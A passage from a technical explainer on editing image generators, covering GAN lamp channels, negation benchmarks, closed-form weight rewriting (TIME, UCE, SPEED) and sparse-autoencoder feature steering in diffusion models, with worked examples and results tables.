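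Adjusting the single channel can also leave reflected light unchanged. Marks points out that in his example, the lamps dim but their light on the wall stays. According to Bau, the group found about 20 more neurons that controlled subtler lighting effects. A realistic change would have to adjust some of these as well.

The channel also changed every lamp in the room together, and the researchers could not find a neuron for just one of two lamps. Cui and colleagues solved this by changing the channel in only part of the grid. A segmentation network finds the largest lamp, and a mask *M* marks the area around it, fading with distance. The style at each location is then

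*S* = *S*<sub>m</sub> ∘ *M* + *S*<sub>0</sub> ∘ (1 − *M*)

where *S*<sub>0</sub> contains the original values and *S*<sub>m</sub> has the lamp channel set to the new value *m*. If the channel was at 2 and *m* is 10, it becomes 10 at the centre of the lamp, 6 where the mask has faded to one half, and stays at 2 elsewhere. In their example, the left lamp became brighter and the right one did not change. The channel determines what changes and the mask determines where, as with the brush strokes in GAN Paint.

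### From generated rooms to real photographs

All of this applies to pictures the GAN itself generated. To edit a photograph, an engineer first has to find a code that makes the GAN reproduce it, which is called inversion. Cui and colleagues found that inversion reproduced complicated rooms poorly and often left out the lamps.

They therefore trained a second network that takes a photograph and a brightness setting and produces a relit photograph. The GAN generated the training data, so no one had to photograph or label thousands of rooms. For each random code, it generated one ordinary bedroom image and one with the lamp channel raised, so the two images differed mainly in lighting.

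To avoid the dark patches, Cui and colleagues reversed the pair for half of the training examples, making the brightened picture the input and the original the target. The second network could then learn to dim lamps from the realistic change between these two pictures, without imitating a negative setting of the channel. In the examples they show, reversed training left fewer dark patches and removed reflected light from ceilings more cleanly.

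To test the methods, Cui and colleagues collected Lonoff, a set of 306 photographs of indoor spaces taken from a tripod with different lamps switched on. Each method had to turn on all the lights in a photograph, and the result was compared with a real photograph of the same room with every light on. There were 206 pairs of starting and reference photographs. Each method produced images at three brightness levels, and only the best one counted.

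| Method | Mean squared pixel error | FID |
|---|---|---|
| Second network | 0.084 | 1.84 |
| Second network without adjustable brightness | 0.103 | 1.98 |
| GAN inversion with e4e | 0.115 | 25.79 |
| GAN inversion with ADA | 0.153 | 19.73 |

The second network came closest to the real photographs. The gap in FID is less informative than it looks, because the test used photographs of bedrooms as inputs and compared the outputs with other photographs of bedrooms. A method that returned every photograph unchanged would also score extremely well. Cui and colleagues calculated the ADA figure from 2,500 pictures instead of 50,000, so it is hard to compare with the others.

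None of the accuracy scores covers turning lights off, which Cui and colleagues left out because a room in Lonoff with every light off would be pitch black. The most famous use of the lamp channel is therefore supported only by example pictures. Some are impressive because the network adjusted fires and road signs although it had trained only on bedrooms. In others, it turned off a torch but left the torch's light on the table, or lit up a cat.

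### Do current generators obey "no" and "unlit"?

DALL-E 2 is an old system, so its failure in 2022 or 2023 is weak evidence about how well prompts work today. Two benchmarks from 2026 test whether newer generators can leave out what a prompt excludes.

*NegT2IBench* (Elfatairy, Bravo and colleagues, 2026) compares prompts such as "a red cup" and "a non-red cup". Object detectors and other vision networks check the pictures, and every object in the prompt has to appear, so a generator can't pass by leaving out the cup. The test covered 211,200 pictures from eleven models. Nine models did worse on prompts with one negated statement than on prompts with one positive statement. The other two were versions of Stable Diffusion 1.5, an old model that was also weak on the positive statements.

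The size of the drop depends on what the prompt negates. Average accuracy fell from 85.0% to 31.3% for colour, but only from 45.8% to 43.2% for whether two objects are near each other. The best model on single negated statements, Janus-Pro-7B, reached 54.8%. In 41.5% of all failed statements, the picture showed exactly what the prompt had excluded.

"Non-red" should be easy to satisfy, since a generator that picked one of the benchmark's ten colours at random would avoid red nine times out of ten. The 31.3% average for colour suggests that mentioning a colour makes it more likely to appear, even after "non-". Elfatairy and colleagues acknowledge that the benchmark can't confirm this, because it has no control prompts that ask for a cup without mentioning colour.

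Gautam, Bharati and colleagues (2026), in *T2I Models Rarely Invert Negation but Often Fail to Suppress Negated Concepts*, come closer to the lamp problem. Their examples include "a desk without a lamp" and "an unlit lamp on the table". They pair each negated prompt with a positive one and use three vision networks to estimate how strongly the excluded thing appears in each picture. The score is

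NSI = *R*<sup>+</sup> − *R*<sup>−</sup>

where *R*<sup>+</sup> is the estimate for the positive prompt and *R*<sup>−</sup> the estimate for the negated one. If the networks give "lit lamp" 0.8 in the first picture and 0.7 in the second, the score is 0.1. A generator that always obeyed would score close to 1.

Three models with public weights, FLUX.2, Qwen-Image-2512 and Stable Diffusion 3.5, scored between 0.02 and 0.04. Two commercial systems scored higher, OpenAI's GPT-Image-1.5 at 0.093 and Google's Gemini-2.5-Flash-Image at 0.090. On identical prompts, GPT-Image-1.5 scored about 3.5 times the average of the public models, but its score was still far from 1.

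The wording of the negation also matters. For all three public models, opposites such as "dirty" instead of "clean" worked best, words with a negative prefix such as "unlit" came second, and phrases such as "no streetlights" worked worst. For FLUX.2, the scores were 0.058 for opposites, 0.029 for prefixes and 0.027 for phrases. A prompt-writer may therefore do slightly better with "dark lamp" than with "unlit lamp", though all the scores are very low.

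The automatic scores partly reflect weak scorers. CLIP, one of the three scoring networks, gave nearly the same value to both pictures in a pair whatever they showed, which pushes the score toward zero. Human raters provided a more direct measure. They saw only a picture and a positive description, such as "lit lamp", and found the excluded thing in 87.3% of the pictures that FLUX.2 and Qwen-Image-2512 made from negated prompts. They did not rate pictures from the commercial systems, and their agreement was limited.

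The two benchmarks give different success rates. Elfatairy and colleagues report 29% accuracy on single negated statements for the same version of FLUX.2, while raters in the other study counted clear successes in about 6% of cases across FLUX.2 and Qwen-Image-2512. The prompts and definitions of success differ, so neither figure reliably estimates how often a request for an unlit lamp would work. In both benchmarks, though, generators frequently draw what the prompt excludes, which makes Bau's account of failed prompts believable for more recent models too.

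Teaching the text encoder about negation has not been enough so far. Elfatairy and colleagues replaced the encoder of Stable Diffusion 1.5 with NegationCLIP, a version of CLIP trained to handle negation, and overall accuracy rose only from 14.5% to 14.9%. The two runs also used different guidance scales, so even this small gain is uncertain. *Negation without Confusion* (2026) instead alters the vectors that represent the prompt, and uses human comparisons to evaluate the results for prompts such as "a shirt with no sleeves". Many image tools also have a negative prompt field, where users list what they don't want. Guidance then steers the picture away from those words, so the generator doesn't have to interpret "no" or "unlit".

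## Can a rule stored in the weights be rewritten directly?

Prompts and unit switches don't change a generator's weights, so someone who wants unlit lamps in every bedroom has to repeat the intervention for every picture. Switching units also can't override the response of later layers, which stopped doors from appearing in the sky. In *Rewriting a Deep Generative Model*, Bau, Liu and colleagues (2020) change the weights that produce such responses, so that every later picture follows the new rule. In one example, a church generator draws treetops where it used to draw domes.

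### One layer as a memory

The method treats a single layer as a memory of key-value pairs. At each location in its grid, the layer multiplies a vector of input activations, the key *k*, by a weight matrix *W* to get another vector, the value *v* = *Wk*. In a typical layer, the key has 512 numbers and the value has 2,304, which describe a three-by-three patch of locations in 256 channels.

Similar places in different pictures produce similar keys, so one key can stand for "the top of a tower". Its value determines what the generator draws there, such as a dome. A rule is a key paired with a value, so rewriting the rule means giving its key a new value.

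This would be easy if all keys had length 1 and were at right angles to one another. The matrix *W* = Σ *v*<sub>i</sub>*k*<sub>i</sub><sup>T</sup> would then return every value exactly, and changing one pair would not affect the rest. But a layer that receives 512 numbers can have at most 512 such keys, and it has to handle far more situations than that. Its keys therefore overlap, so changing the value for one key also changes what the layer returns for others.

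Bau and colleagues therefore regard the trained weights *W*<sub>0</sub> as a compromise that minimizes the total squared error Σ‖*v*<sub>i</sub> − *Wk*<sub>i</sub>‖². With the keys as columns of a matrix *K* and the values as columns of *V*, setting the derivative to zero gives

*W*<sub>0</sub>*C* = *VK*<sup>T</sup>, where *C* = *KK*<sup>T</sup>

The matrix *C* summarizes how strongly the stored keys use each direction. The edit asks for the best compromise again, with one condition: the key *k*∗ must now give exactly the new value *v*∗. Under this condition the derivative of the error no longer has to be zero, but each of its rows must be a multiple of *k*∗. Otherwise a small step could lower the error without breaking the condition. This adds one term to the equation:

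*W*<sub>1</sub>*C* = *VK*<sup>T</sup> + Λ*k*∗<sup>T</sup> = *W*<sub>0</sub>*C* + Λ*k*∗<sup>T</sup>

Here Λ is a column of numbers, one for each row of the weights. Multiplying both sides by the inverse of *C* gives the update:

*W*<sub>1</sub> = *W*<sub>0</sub> + Λ(*C*<sup>−1</sup>*k*∗)<sup>T</sup>

In a purely linear layer, the condition *W*<sub>1</sub>*k*∗ = *v*∗ then fixes Λ as (*v*∗ − *W*<sub>0</sub>*k*∗) / (*k*∗<sup>T</sup>*C*<sup>−1</sup>*k*∗).

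The factor *C*<sup>−1</sup> weakens the update along directions that many stored keys share and strengthens it along directions that few of them use. The edit therefore relies on what distinguishes the target key from the others. Of all the matrices that give *k*∗ its new value, the edited matrix causes the smallest total squared change in the outputs for the stored keys. The direction *C*<sup>−1</sup>*k*∗ depends only on the keys, so an engineer can compute *C* once and reuse it for every edit to that layer.

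For example, with weights *W*<sub>0</sub> = [1, 0], the keys (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) give the values 1, 0 and 1. The edit should make (0, 1) give 1. A naive update adds the missing value times the key to the weights, which yields [1, 1] and would be right if the keys did not overlap. For the better update, *C* has rows (2, 1) and (1, 2), so *C*<sup>−1</sup>*k*∗ is (−1/3, 2/3) and Λ is 1.5. The new weights are [1, 0] + 1.5 × (−1/3, 2/3) = [0.5, 1].

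| Key | Original value | After the naive update | After the better update |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| (0, 1), the target | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Total squared change | – | 2 | 1.5 |

Both updates must change the target by 1, but the total squared damage to the other rules is 1 for the naive update and 0.5 for the better one. The better update spreads the damage, so the key (1, 0), which the naive update leaves alone, loses half its value. "Least disturbance" refers to the total damage, and a particular rule can still be damaged more than it would be by a cruder edit.

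Real layers also contain nonlinear steps, such as normalization, so no formula gives Λ. Bau and colleagues keep the direction fixed and search for Λ by gradient descent until the layer's output for *k*∗ is close to *v*∗. In practice, they update all the layer's weights and force the change back into the permitted direction every ten steps. The method still relies on optimization, but the search is much smaller, since Λ has 2,304 entries and a layer of the size above has about 1.2 million weights.

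### Copying, pasting and choosing the context

An interface lets people without technical training define an edit in three steps. To give horses hats, a user brushes over a rider's helmet in one generated picture (copy), places it on a horse's head in another (paste), and marks the heads of a few more horses (context). The copied activations supply the new value, and the paste location supplies the key. The marked heads set the direction of the update, which determines where else the rule applies.

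Applying an edit takes about eight seconds on one graphics card. The edited generator then puts hats on horses of different shapes, sizes and poses, although no horse in its training pictures wore one. The user copied the hat from a generated picture, so the method recombines things that the network can already draw.

### Comparison with fine-tuning

Bau and colleagues tested three edits on 10,000 pictures each. One turned closed lips into open-mouthed smiles, and the other two turned church domes into spires or trees. They compared their method with fine-tuning either all the weights or one layer without a fixed direction, using the same few edited examples. They also compared it with Neural Best-Buddies, which finds matching points in two pictures and copies pixels across. To measure side effects, they applied LPIPS only outside the mouth or dome. LPIPS is a learned measure of how different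 two pictures look, with zero meaning no difference.

| Method | Faces that smile | Side effects | Dome pixels turned into spires | Side effects | Dome pixels turned into trees | Side effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 78.4% | – | – | – | – | – |
| Rewriting, with regular projection | 84.4% | 0.04 | 92.0% | 0.02 | 48.7% | 0.03 |
| Rewriting, searching only over Λ | 87.4% | 0.14 | 80.0% | 0.10 | 59.4% | 0.13 |
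| One layer, any direction | 90.9% | 0.30 | 80.7% | 0.29 | 41.3% | 0.45 |
| Fine-tuning all weights | 85.8% | 0.40 | 41.2% | 0.36 | 10.2% | 0.31 |
| Copying pixels | 94.8% | 0.32 | 70.0% | 0.08 | 46.4% | 0.09 |

The fourth row is the most informative because the edit there changes the same layer toward the same target and drops only the restriction on direction. Without that restriction, side effects rise about sevenfold or more in every test. This supports the memory account of the layer, because if that account were wrong, there would be no reason to expect that particular direction to help.

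The success rates are more mixed. For smiles, rewriting with projection had a lower success rate than every rival except the version with a single marked context. In the tree test, it converted only half the dome pixels, and marking only one context lowered that figure to 39.7%. Human raters found the fully fine-tuned pictures more realistic than the rewritten ones in only 9% of comparisons for smiles and 27% for spires. They also preferred the unedited church to the one with spires 64% of the time, so the edit reduced realism somewhat.

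Fine-tuning did badly here because it had only a handful of examples, and a generator with 30 million weights can fit those without learning a general rule. The experiment is good evidence about how to use a few examples, but it does not test the fine-tuning methods that score thousands of new pictures against an objective.

### Watermarks and reflected light

The church generator sometimes imitates the watermarks of stock photographs. Of 1,000 pictures, 64 had visible text in the middle and 26 had it at the bottom. Setting 30 text-related units to zero, as in GAN Dissection, removed all the text in the middle but left six cases at the bottom. Zeroing 60 units left four cases and began to change the churches themselves. A rewrite in a single direction removed all the text in both places.

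The rewrite outperformed the 30-unit method even though its target was a picture cleaned by that method. This is probably because text corresponds to a mixture of many units, each of which also helps draw other things. Zeroing the units removes everything they contribute, whereas a rewrite can target that particular mixture.

A second experiment concerned reflected light, which the bedroom GAN's lamp channel could leave unchanged. In a generator of kitchens, Bau and colleagues found a rule that brightens shiny tabletops when a window is added. To reverse this rule, they generated 15 kitchens with and without windows, and a user marked the reflected light. They then searched for a change in one direction of one layer that would swap the bright and dim reflections. After they edited the sixth layer, adding windows made the tabletops darker.

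The rewrite changed the relation between two distant parts of the picture. Setting a reflection unit to a fixed value could not do this, because the tabletops would then be bright or dark regardless of the windows. The evidence is a set of example pictures, with no count of how often the reversal worked.

The same update can also correct image classifiers. *Editing a classifier by rewriting its prediction rules* (2021) uses it to help a classifier recognize vehicles with wooden wheels, and *Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors* (2026) builds on it.

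### From text to pictures: TIME

A text-to-image diffusion model contains a memory that is more convenient to edit. In cross-attention, two fixed matrices turn each token's text vector *c* into an attention key and an attention value. In the memory's terms, however, *c* is the key and both computed vectors are stored values. The matrices receive only text, so their outputs for a prompt are the same at every denoising step. The matrices are also truly linear, so a formula gives the best edit without a search.

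Orgad, Kawar and Belinkov (2023), in *Editing Implicit Assumptions in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, used this to change what a model assumes when a prompt leaves something open. Their method, TIME, takes a source prompt such as "a pack of roses" and a destination prompt such as "a pack of blue roses". The text encoder lets words influence one another, so the vector for "roses" in the second prompt already carries some of the blueness. TIME edits each matrix so that the plain "roses" vector *c*<sub>i</sub> produces what the blue one, *c*<sub>i</sub>∗, used to produce. It minimizes

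Σ<sub>i</sub> ‖*W*′*c*<sub>i</sub> − *Wc*<sub>i</sub>∗‖² + λ‖*W*′ − *W*‖²

where λ sets how strongly the new matrix *W*′ must resemble the old one. The solution is

*W*′ = (λ*W* + Σ<sub>i</sub> *Wc*<sub>i</sub>∗*c*<sub>i</sub><sup>T</sup>)(λ*I* + Σ<sub>i</sub> *c*<sub>i</sub>*c*<sub>i</sub><sup>T</sup>)<sup>−1</sup>

For a single token, this reduces to adding (*Wc*∗ − *Wc*)*c*<sup>T</sup> / (λ + ‖*c*‖²). The update again has a single direction, but here it is *c* itself, without the correction by *C*<sup>−1</sup>. TIME does not account for which other words matter and penalizes all changes to the matrix equally. With a very small λ, it would produce the naive update in the small example.

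On Stable Diffusion 1.4, the edit changes 2.2% of the weights and takes about 0.4 seconds. Orgad and colleagues tested 104 edits, each with five related prompts whose images should change and five neighbouring prompts whose images should not. For example, if an edit makes dogs green, a puppy should also be green, but a cat should not. They used CLIP to judge the pictures.

| Share of pictures that CLIP judged correct | Before the edit | After the edit | Unedited model with the attribute in the prompt where wanted |
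|---|---|---|---|
| Edited prompt shows the new attribute | 10.5% | 88.1% | 98.1% |
| Related prompts show it | 12.3% | 69.0% | 94.7% |
| Neighbouring prompts do not show it | 90.1% | 68.3% | 90.1% |

The edit usually works, but it also changes many neighbouring concepts. Ordinary quality checks did not detect this, and FID on captions of everyday scenes even improved slightly, from 12.67 to 12.10. The side effects of a weight edit are concentrated in concepts close to the edited one, and few random test prompts involve those concepts.

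In a small test of eight edits, fine-tuning the text encoder toward the same outputs did worse than TIME. When both methods got related prompts right about 67% of the time, neighbouring prompts stayed correct 65% of the time with TIME and 38% with fine-tuning. Fine-tuning took ten minutes. Orgad and colleagues varied only the strength of one safeguard in the fine-tuning, so a better-tuned version might close some of the gap.

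TIME also depends on the model's ability to draw what the destination prompt describes. Orgad and colleagues began with 147 edits and dropped 43 because the unedited model failed to draw the attribute even when the prompt named it. In the bedroom example, a generator that draws lit lamps when the prompt asks for unlit ones would give TIME the wrong target. Rewriting a GAN avoids that problem because the user points to part of a picture instead of describing it.

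### Evening out the pictures of professions

Stable Diffusion's assumptions include stereotypes. When Orgad and colleagues prompted it for pictures of a CEO, only 4% showed women. They used TIME to move 35 professions toward an equal split, with source prompts such as "a CEO" and destination prompts such as "a female CEO". For each profession, they searched for the λ that brought the split closest to equal.

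The measure of bias is |*F* − 50| / 50, where *F* is the percentage of pictures that show women. It is 0 for an equal split and 1 when everyone has the same gender. Editing the model lowered the average bias from 0.57 to 0.28. The share of women rose from 4% to 35% among CEOs and from 2% to 50% among farmers. It fell from 85% to 35% among teachers, overshooting the 50% target, and nurses remained 92% female. Adding a randomly chosen gender to each prompt reduced bias further, to 0.14, but the added gender can clash with the user's request. The edited model still drew only women for "a pregnant doctor".

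When TIME edited all the professions together, with one shared λ, the average bias fell only to 0.48. The edits interfered with one another. For example, editing the model to show more women as software developers also produced more female CEOs. In a separate test, making 82 varied edits at once changed the pictures for the edited prompts 89% of the time, but pictures for neighbouring prompts stayed correct only 47% of the time.

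Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, address the interference by naming the concepts to protect. Unified Concept Editing (UCE) takes a set *E* of concepts to edit and a set *P* to preserve, and minimizes

Σ<sub>*E*</sub> ‖*W*′*c*<sub>i</sub> − *v*<sub>i</sub>∗‖² + Σ<sub>*P*</sub> ‖*W*′*c*<sub>j</sub> − *Wc*<sub>j</sub>‖²

Setting the derivative to zero again gives a formula:

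*W*′ = (Σ<sub>*E*</sub> *v*<sub>i</sub>∗*c*<sub>i</sub><sup>T</sup> + Σ<sub>*P*</sub> *Wc*<sub>j</sub>*c*<sub>j</sub><sup>T</sup>)(Σ<sub>*E*</sub> *c*<sub>i</sub>*c*<sub>i</sub><sup>T</sup> + Σ<sub>*P*</sub> *c*<sub>j</sub>*c*<sub>j</sub><sup>T</sup>)<sup>−1</sup>

The last bracket plays the role of *C*. TIME is the special case in which the protected vectors are the coordinate axes, scaled to match λ. The formula also covers MEMIT, a method for editing many facts in a language model.

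Unlike the GAN method, UCE does not require the edit to succeed completely. In the small example, editing (0, 1) and protecting the other two keys gives *W*′ = [0.67, 0.67], and the values become 0.67, 0.67 and 1.33. The total squared change is only 0.67, but the edited value moves just two thirds of the way to its target.

The choice of *v*∗ determines the kind of edit. To erase an artist's style, Gandikota and colleagues send the artist's name to the output for "art". To tone down nudity, they send the word to the output for an empty prompt. To balance a profession, they add adjustable amounts of attributes such as "male" and "female":

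*v*∗ = *W*(*c* + α<sub>1</sub>*a*<sub>1</sub> + α<sub>2</sub>*a*<sub>2</sub> + …)

No formula gives the right amounts α, so the method generates pictures, uses CLIP to count the genders, adjusts α and edits the model again. Once a profession comes within 5% of the target, the method adds it to the protected list. This process controls an internal edit from outside the model, using measurements of its pictures.

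In the paper's test, average bias fell from 0.67 to 0.22, compared with 0.44 for TIME. Adding a protected list to TIME lowered its figure to 0.31, so protection accounts for much of the improvement over TIME, and the adjustment loop may account for some of the rest. Three of the 36 professions listed became less balanced, including counsellors, for whom bias rose from 0.06 to 0.40. CLIP was used both to set the edit strengths and to measure the results, so its errors could affect both stages.

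Gandikota and colleagues also applied the method to race, but judged the results only by looking at the pictures because they considered automatic race classification too unreliable. They warn that correcting one bias can strengthen another. Of 100 pictures Stable Diffusion generated for "a native american person", 96 showed men, so an edit that produces more Native American doctors could also produce more male doctors.

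### How many edits fit into one model?

Gandikota and colleagues tested editing at scale on the styles of 1,000 artists. They erased some styles and protected the rest, then generated pictures from ordinary captions unrelated to the artists. The unedited model's CLIP score, which measures how well pictures match their captions, was 31.3, and its FID was 14.5.

| Artists erased | Artists protected | CLIP match with the caption | FID | Change from the original pictures (LPIPS) |
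|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 990 | 31.5 | 15.6 | 0.13 |
| 100 | 900 | 30.1 | 15.1 | 0.30 |
| 500 | 500 | 21.1 | 72.4 | 0.44 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 16.8 | 85.5 | 0.47 |

With up to 100 erasures, the pictures changed noticeably but still had normal quality and matched their captions fairly well. With 500 erasures, the model was badly damaged. The table doesn't separate the effect of more erasures from the effect of less protection, because each additional erasure also removes an artist from the protected list. But in another test, protecting 500 artists was enough to prevent nearly all interference when the edit erased only ten, so the number of erasures seems to matter apart from the amount of protection.

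*SPEED* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) traces the accumulating damage to UCE's formula, which balances the success of the edit against the protection of other concepts. The paper proves that the formula's error on the protected concepts cannot reach zero. SPEED instead allows only updates that have no effect on those concepts. It finds the directions at right angles to every protected text vector, which together form the null space, and uses a matrix *P* (here a projection, not a set) to confine the update Δ to them, so that Δ*Pc* = 0 for every protected *c*.

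In the small example, if the list contains only (1, 0), the permitted direction is (0, 1), and the update gives [1, 1]. The target reaches 1 and the protected value stays exactly 1, but the value for the unlisted key (1, 1) rises to 2. If the list contains both (1, 0) and (1, 1), they span the plane, and no edit is possible. In a real model, too, each independent vector on the list removes one permitted direction.

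SPEED therefore first computes an edit without protection, then drops from its list of concepts to protect those that this edit would disturb less than average. It adds variations of the remaining concepts and holds fixed certain vectors that every prompt shares, such as the one that marks the start of the text. Li and colleagues report erasing 100 celebrities in five seconds, with less damage to other concepts than earlier methods. *Closed-Form Concept Erasure via Double Projections* (2026) also reports edits within a few seconds and little damage to other concepts, on both Stable Diffusion and a flow-matching model.

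### Do the formulas work on newer generators?

Most of this evidence comes from early versions of Stable Diffusion. *Empty SPACE* (2026) reports that ordinary closed-form edits often fail on a larger model, Stable Diffusion XL. To address this, it applies closed-form edits repeatedly while setting more of the cross-attention weights to zero.

Multimodal diffusion transformers pose a more basic problem because their text vectors change as the picture forms, so a deeper layer no longer receives the same input every time it processes the word "lamp". *Haste Makes Waste?* (2026) reports that in FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3.5, UCE and SPEED instead edit the first layers that convert the text for the image network. It warns that methods designed for the older models may not transfer cleanly.

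In *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models*, Kumar, Joly and colleagues (2026) measured how well UCE does there. They also included Infinity, a generator that produces a picture piece by piece at increasing resolution. They used LLaVA, a vision-language model, to judge whether each picture showed the requested object or style. In the table, the unedited rate of absence is 100% minus LLaVA's recognition rate on unedited pictures.

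| Model and type of concept | Target absent, unedited | Target absent after UCE | Others of the same type recognized, unedited | Others recognized after UCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5, objects | 5.7% | 84.5% | 94.3% | 82.2% |
| FLUX.1, objects | 4.7% | 87.5% | 95.3% | 82.3% |
| Infinity-8B, objects | 3.6% | 75.4% | 96.4% | 69.4% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5, styles | 37.9% | 61.8% | 62.1% | 61.9% |
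| FLUX.1, styles | 68.2% | 67.4% | 31.8% | 34.8% |
| Infinity-8B, styles | 36.8% | 76.8% | 63.2% | 58.8% |

Object removal clearly carries over to the newer designs, but it lowers the recognition of other objects by 12 to 27 percentage points. Style removal had no measurable effect on FLUX.1. LLaVA failed to recognize the requested style in 67% of images after the edit, which counts as a 67% success rate, but it failed about as often with the unedited model. Kumar and colleagues ran UCE for comparison with their own method and may have tuned it less carefully.

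UCE and LocoEdit, another closed-form method, performed much worse when up to ten styles were removed one after another than when they were removed all at once. Each new edit starts from weights that earlier edits have already altered, and it preserves the altered outputs as if they were the originals. An engineer who keeps the original weights can avoid this by recomputing all the edits together whenever the list grows, which takes UCE only about half a second per concept on these models.

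## Do internal controls work in diffusion models and transformers?

Overwriting an activation affects only the image being generated, unlike rewriting a weight, so an engineer can discard a failed edit and try another. Overwriting activations worked well in GANs, but it is harder in diffusion models and transformers for three reasons.

A diffusion model runs its network many times for each picture, so later steps can build on a change made at one step or undo it. The meaning of an activation can also shift between steps, because early steps settle the layout and late ones refine details. A channel that marks a lamp's position at first may respond to the texture of its shade later. StyleGAN2 passes every picture through a vector of 512 numbers, but a diffusion model has no single compact code for the whole picture. It starts from a full grid of noise, and information about the finished picture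 builds up across locations, layers and steps.

### The bottleneck and the attention map

An early substitute for the missing code came from the middle of the U-Net, where the grid is coarsest. Researchers call the activations at this bottleneck h-space. According to *Discovering Interpretable Directions in the Semantic Latent Space of Diffusion Models* (2023), Kwon and colleagues edited pictures there with a method called Asyrp, short for asymmetric reverse process. In a sampler that adds no fresh noise, each step combines two terms:

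*x*<sub>t−1</sub> = √ᾱ<sub>t−1</sub> · *P*<sub>t</sub> + *D*<sub>t</sub>

*P*<sub>t</sub> is the current estimate of the finished picture, *D*<sub>t</sub> adds back the noise needed for the next step, and ᾱ rises from about 0 for pure noise to 1 for a clean picture. Both terms depend on the predicted noise. Asyrp adds a change Δ*h* to the bottleneck when computing *P*<sub>t</sub>, but not when computing *D*<sub>t</sub>.

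For example, suppose ᾱ goes from 0.50 to 0.52 in one step, and an edit raises the predicted noise at some pixel by 0.1. The first term falls by 0.072 and the second rises by 0.069, so the changes nearly cancel and the pixel moves by only 0.003. If the edit affects only the first term, the pixel moves by 0.072.

*Discovering Interpretable Directions* joins the bottleneck activations from all the steps into one long vector and adds a difference vector that puts a smile on a face. *Unsupervised Discovery of Interpretable Directions in h-space of Pre-trained Diffusion Models* (2023) applies such changes only while the picture's main content forms. *Through Van Gogh's Eyes* (2026) still uses h-space, in this case to transfer artists' styles, and reports that clusters for different styles stay well separated at every step despite the noise. Diffusion transformers have no comparable bottleneck,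 so h-space methods don't carry over to them directly.

The other early method, Prompt-to-Prompt, edits attention maps. Hertz and colleagues generate a picture and save its attention map *M* at every step. They then start again from the same noise with a changed prompt, replacing the new maps with the saved ones. The saved maps fix which part of the picture each word affects, so changing "lamp" to "candle" puts a candle where the lamp stood. Stopping the replacement partway through lets the new object's shape differ more from the old one's. An engineer can also scale one word's column of *M* to strengthen or weaken that word's effect. The content of the edit still comes from the prompt, so, like TIME, the method handles requests such as "unlit lamp" poorly.

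### Splitting an activation into features

Single units are often hard to use because one unit may respond to several unrelated things. A network can represent more concepts than it has channels if each concept corresponds to a direction, a particular mixture of many channels. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to recover these directions. It has an encoder, which turns an activation vector *h* into a list of coefficients *s*, and a decoder, which turns the coefficients back into an approximation *h*′:

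*s* = σ(*W*<sub>enc</sub>(*h* − *b*<sub>pre</sub>) + *b*<sub>act</sub>)

*h*′ = *W*<sub>dec</sub>*s* + *b*<sub>pre</sub>

The two *b* vectors are learned offsets, and σ is a function that sets many coefficients to zero. Each column of *W*<sub>dec</sub> is a direction in the generator's activations, called a feature. There are usually several times as many features as channels, but only a few of them are active at once. Training lowers the loss

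‖*h* − *h*′‖² + λ‖*s*‖<sub>1</sub>

where the first term measures the reconstruction error and the second is the sum of the coefficients' sizes, which favours using few of them. A popular variant, the TopK SAE, drops the second term and simply keeps the *k* largest coefficients.

For example, suppose an activation has two channels with values (1.2, 1.6), and the available features are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). If the encoder measures how strongly each feature matches the activation, the coefficients are 1.2, 1.6 and 2. Keeping only the largest gives 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.2, 1.6), so a single feature reproduces both channels exactly. Keeping all three would give (2.4, 3.2), twice the original activation.

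Nothing in the loss mentions lamps or people. Someone has to find out afterwards what each feature stands for, if anything.

### One intervention from start to finish

Surkov, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *One-Step is Enough*, applied SAEs to SDXL Turbo, a version of Stable Diffusion XL that makes a picture in one to four steps. Their procedure runs as follows:

1. **Record activations.** They generated pictures for 1.5 million captions, each in a single step. They recorded what four of the U-Net's 11 cross-attention blocks add to the activations, choosing the four with the largest effect on the picture. Each block works on a 16 × 16 grid, so this gave 384 million vectors per block.
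2. **Train the SAE.** Each block gets its own SAE, shared by all locations. The best ones have 5,120 features and keep 160 active at each location.
3. **Label a feature.** A person looks at the pictures and places where the feature is most active, and at what happens when it is turned up.
4. **Add its direction.** A user paints a region and sets a strength. At every location in that region, the program adds the feature to the block's output.
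5. **Inspect the picture.** The user compares it with one from the same prompt and noise without the edit.

In symbols, the fourth step replaces the block's output Δ*D* at location (*i*, *j*) with

Δ*D*′<sub>ij</sub> = Δ*D*<sub>ij</sub> + α*M*<sub>ij</sub>*f*

where *f* is the feature, α is the strength, and *M* (here a mask, not an attention map) is 1 inside the painted region and 0 outside it. A negative α subtracts the feature.

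Classifier-free guidance complicates this step. If adding a feature shifts the noise prediction by δ and an engineer adds it both with and without the prompt, the difference between the two predictions stays the same, so guidance doesn't amplify the edit and the combined prediction moves by only δ. Surkov and colleagues instead add the feature to the run with the prompt and subtract it from the run without. This moves the combined prediction by (2*s* − 1)δ, where *s* is the guidance scale, or 14δ at a scale of 7.5.

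The SAE was trained only on single-step generation, so it was unclear whether its features would work when the network runs repeatedly. Explained variance, the share of the variation in the activations that the SAE reproduces, stayed high through all four steps of SDXL Turbo and all 20 steps of a different model, the original Stable Diffusion XL. Largely the same features were also active from one step to the next, so their meaning seems fairly stable in these models.

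Surkov and colleagues built a benchmark, RIEBench, to measure control. It generates two pictures from the same noise, using prompts that differ in one respect, such as a pig and a bunny with big eyes. A segmentation network marks the animal in each picture. The test then generates the bunny again while subtracting some of its features and adding some of the pig's. CLIP measures how well the result fits the pig prompt, and LPIPS measures how much it differs from the original bunny picture.

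The benchmark has 296 examples in nine categories, such as changing an object, a colour or the background. SAE features allowed finer transfers than the network's own units or the unsplit activations. Features from one block worked best for adding, deleting or changing objects, and features from another worked best for colour, background and style. An engineer therefore has to choose the block that suits the edit.

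The test somewhat favours the method because Surkov and colleagues kept only examples in which both pictures showed what they should and the segmentation was correct. The program also finds the features by comparing the two finished pictures, so the desired picture must already exist. The test is good evidence that features carry visual content, but a user who wants a picture of an unlit bedroom may not have one to copy from.

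### Dead features in a larger model

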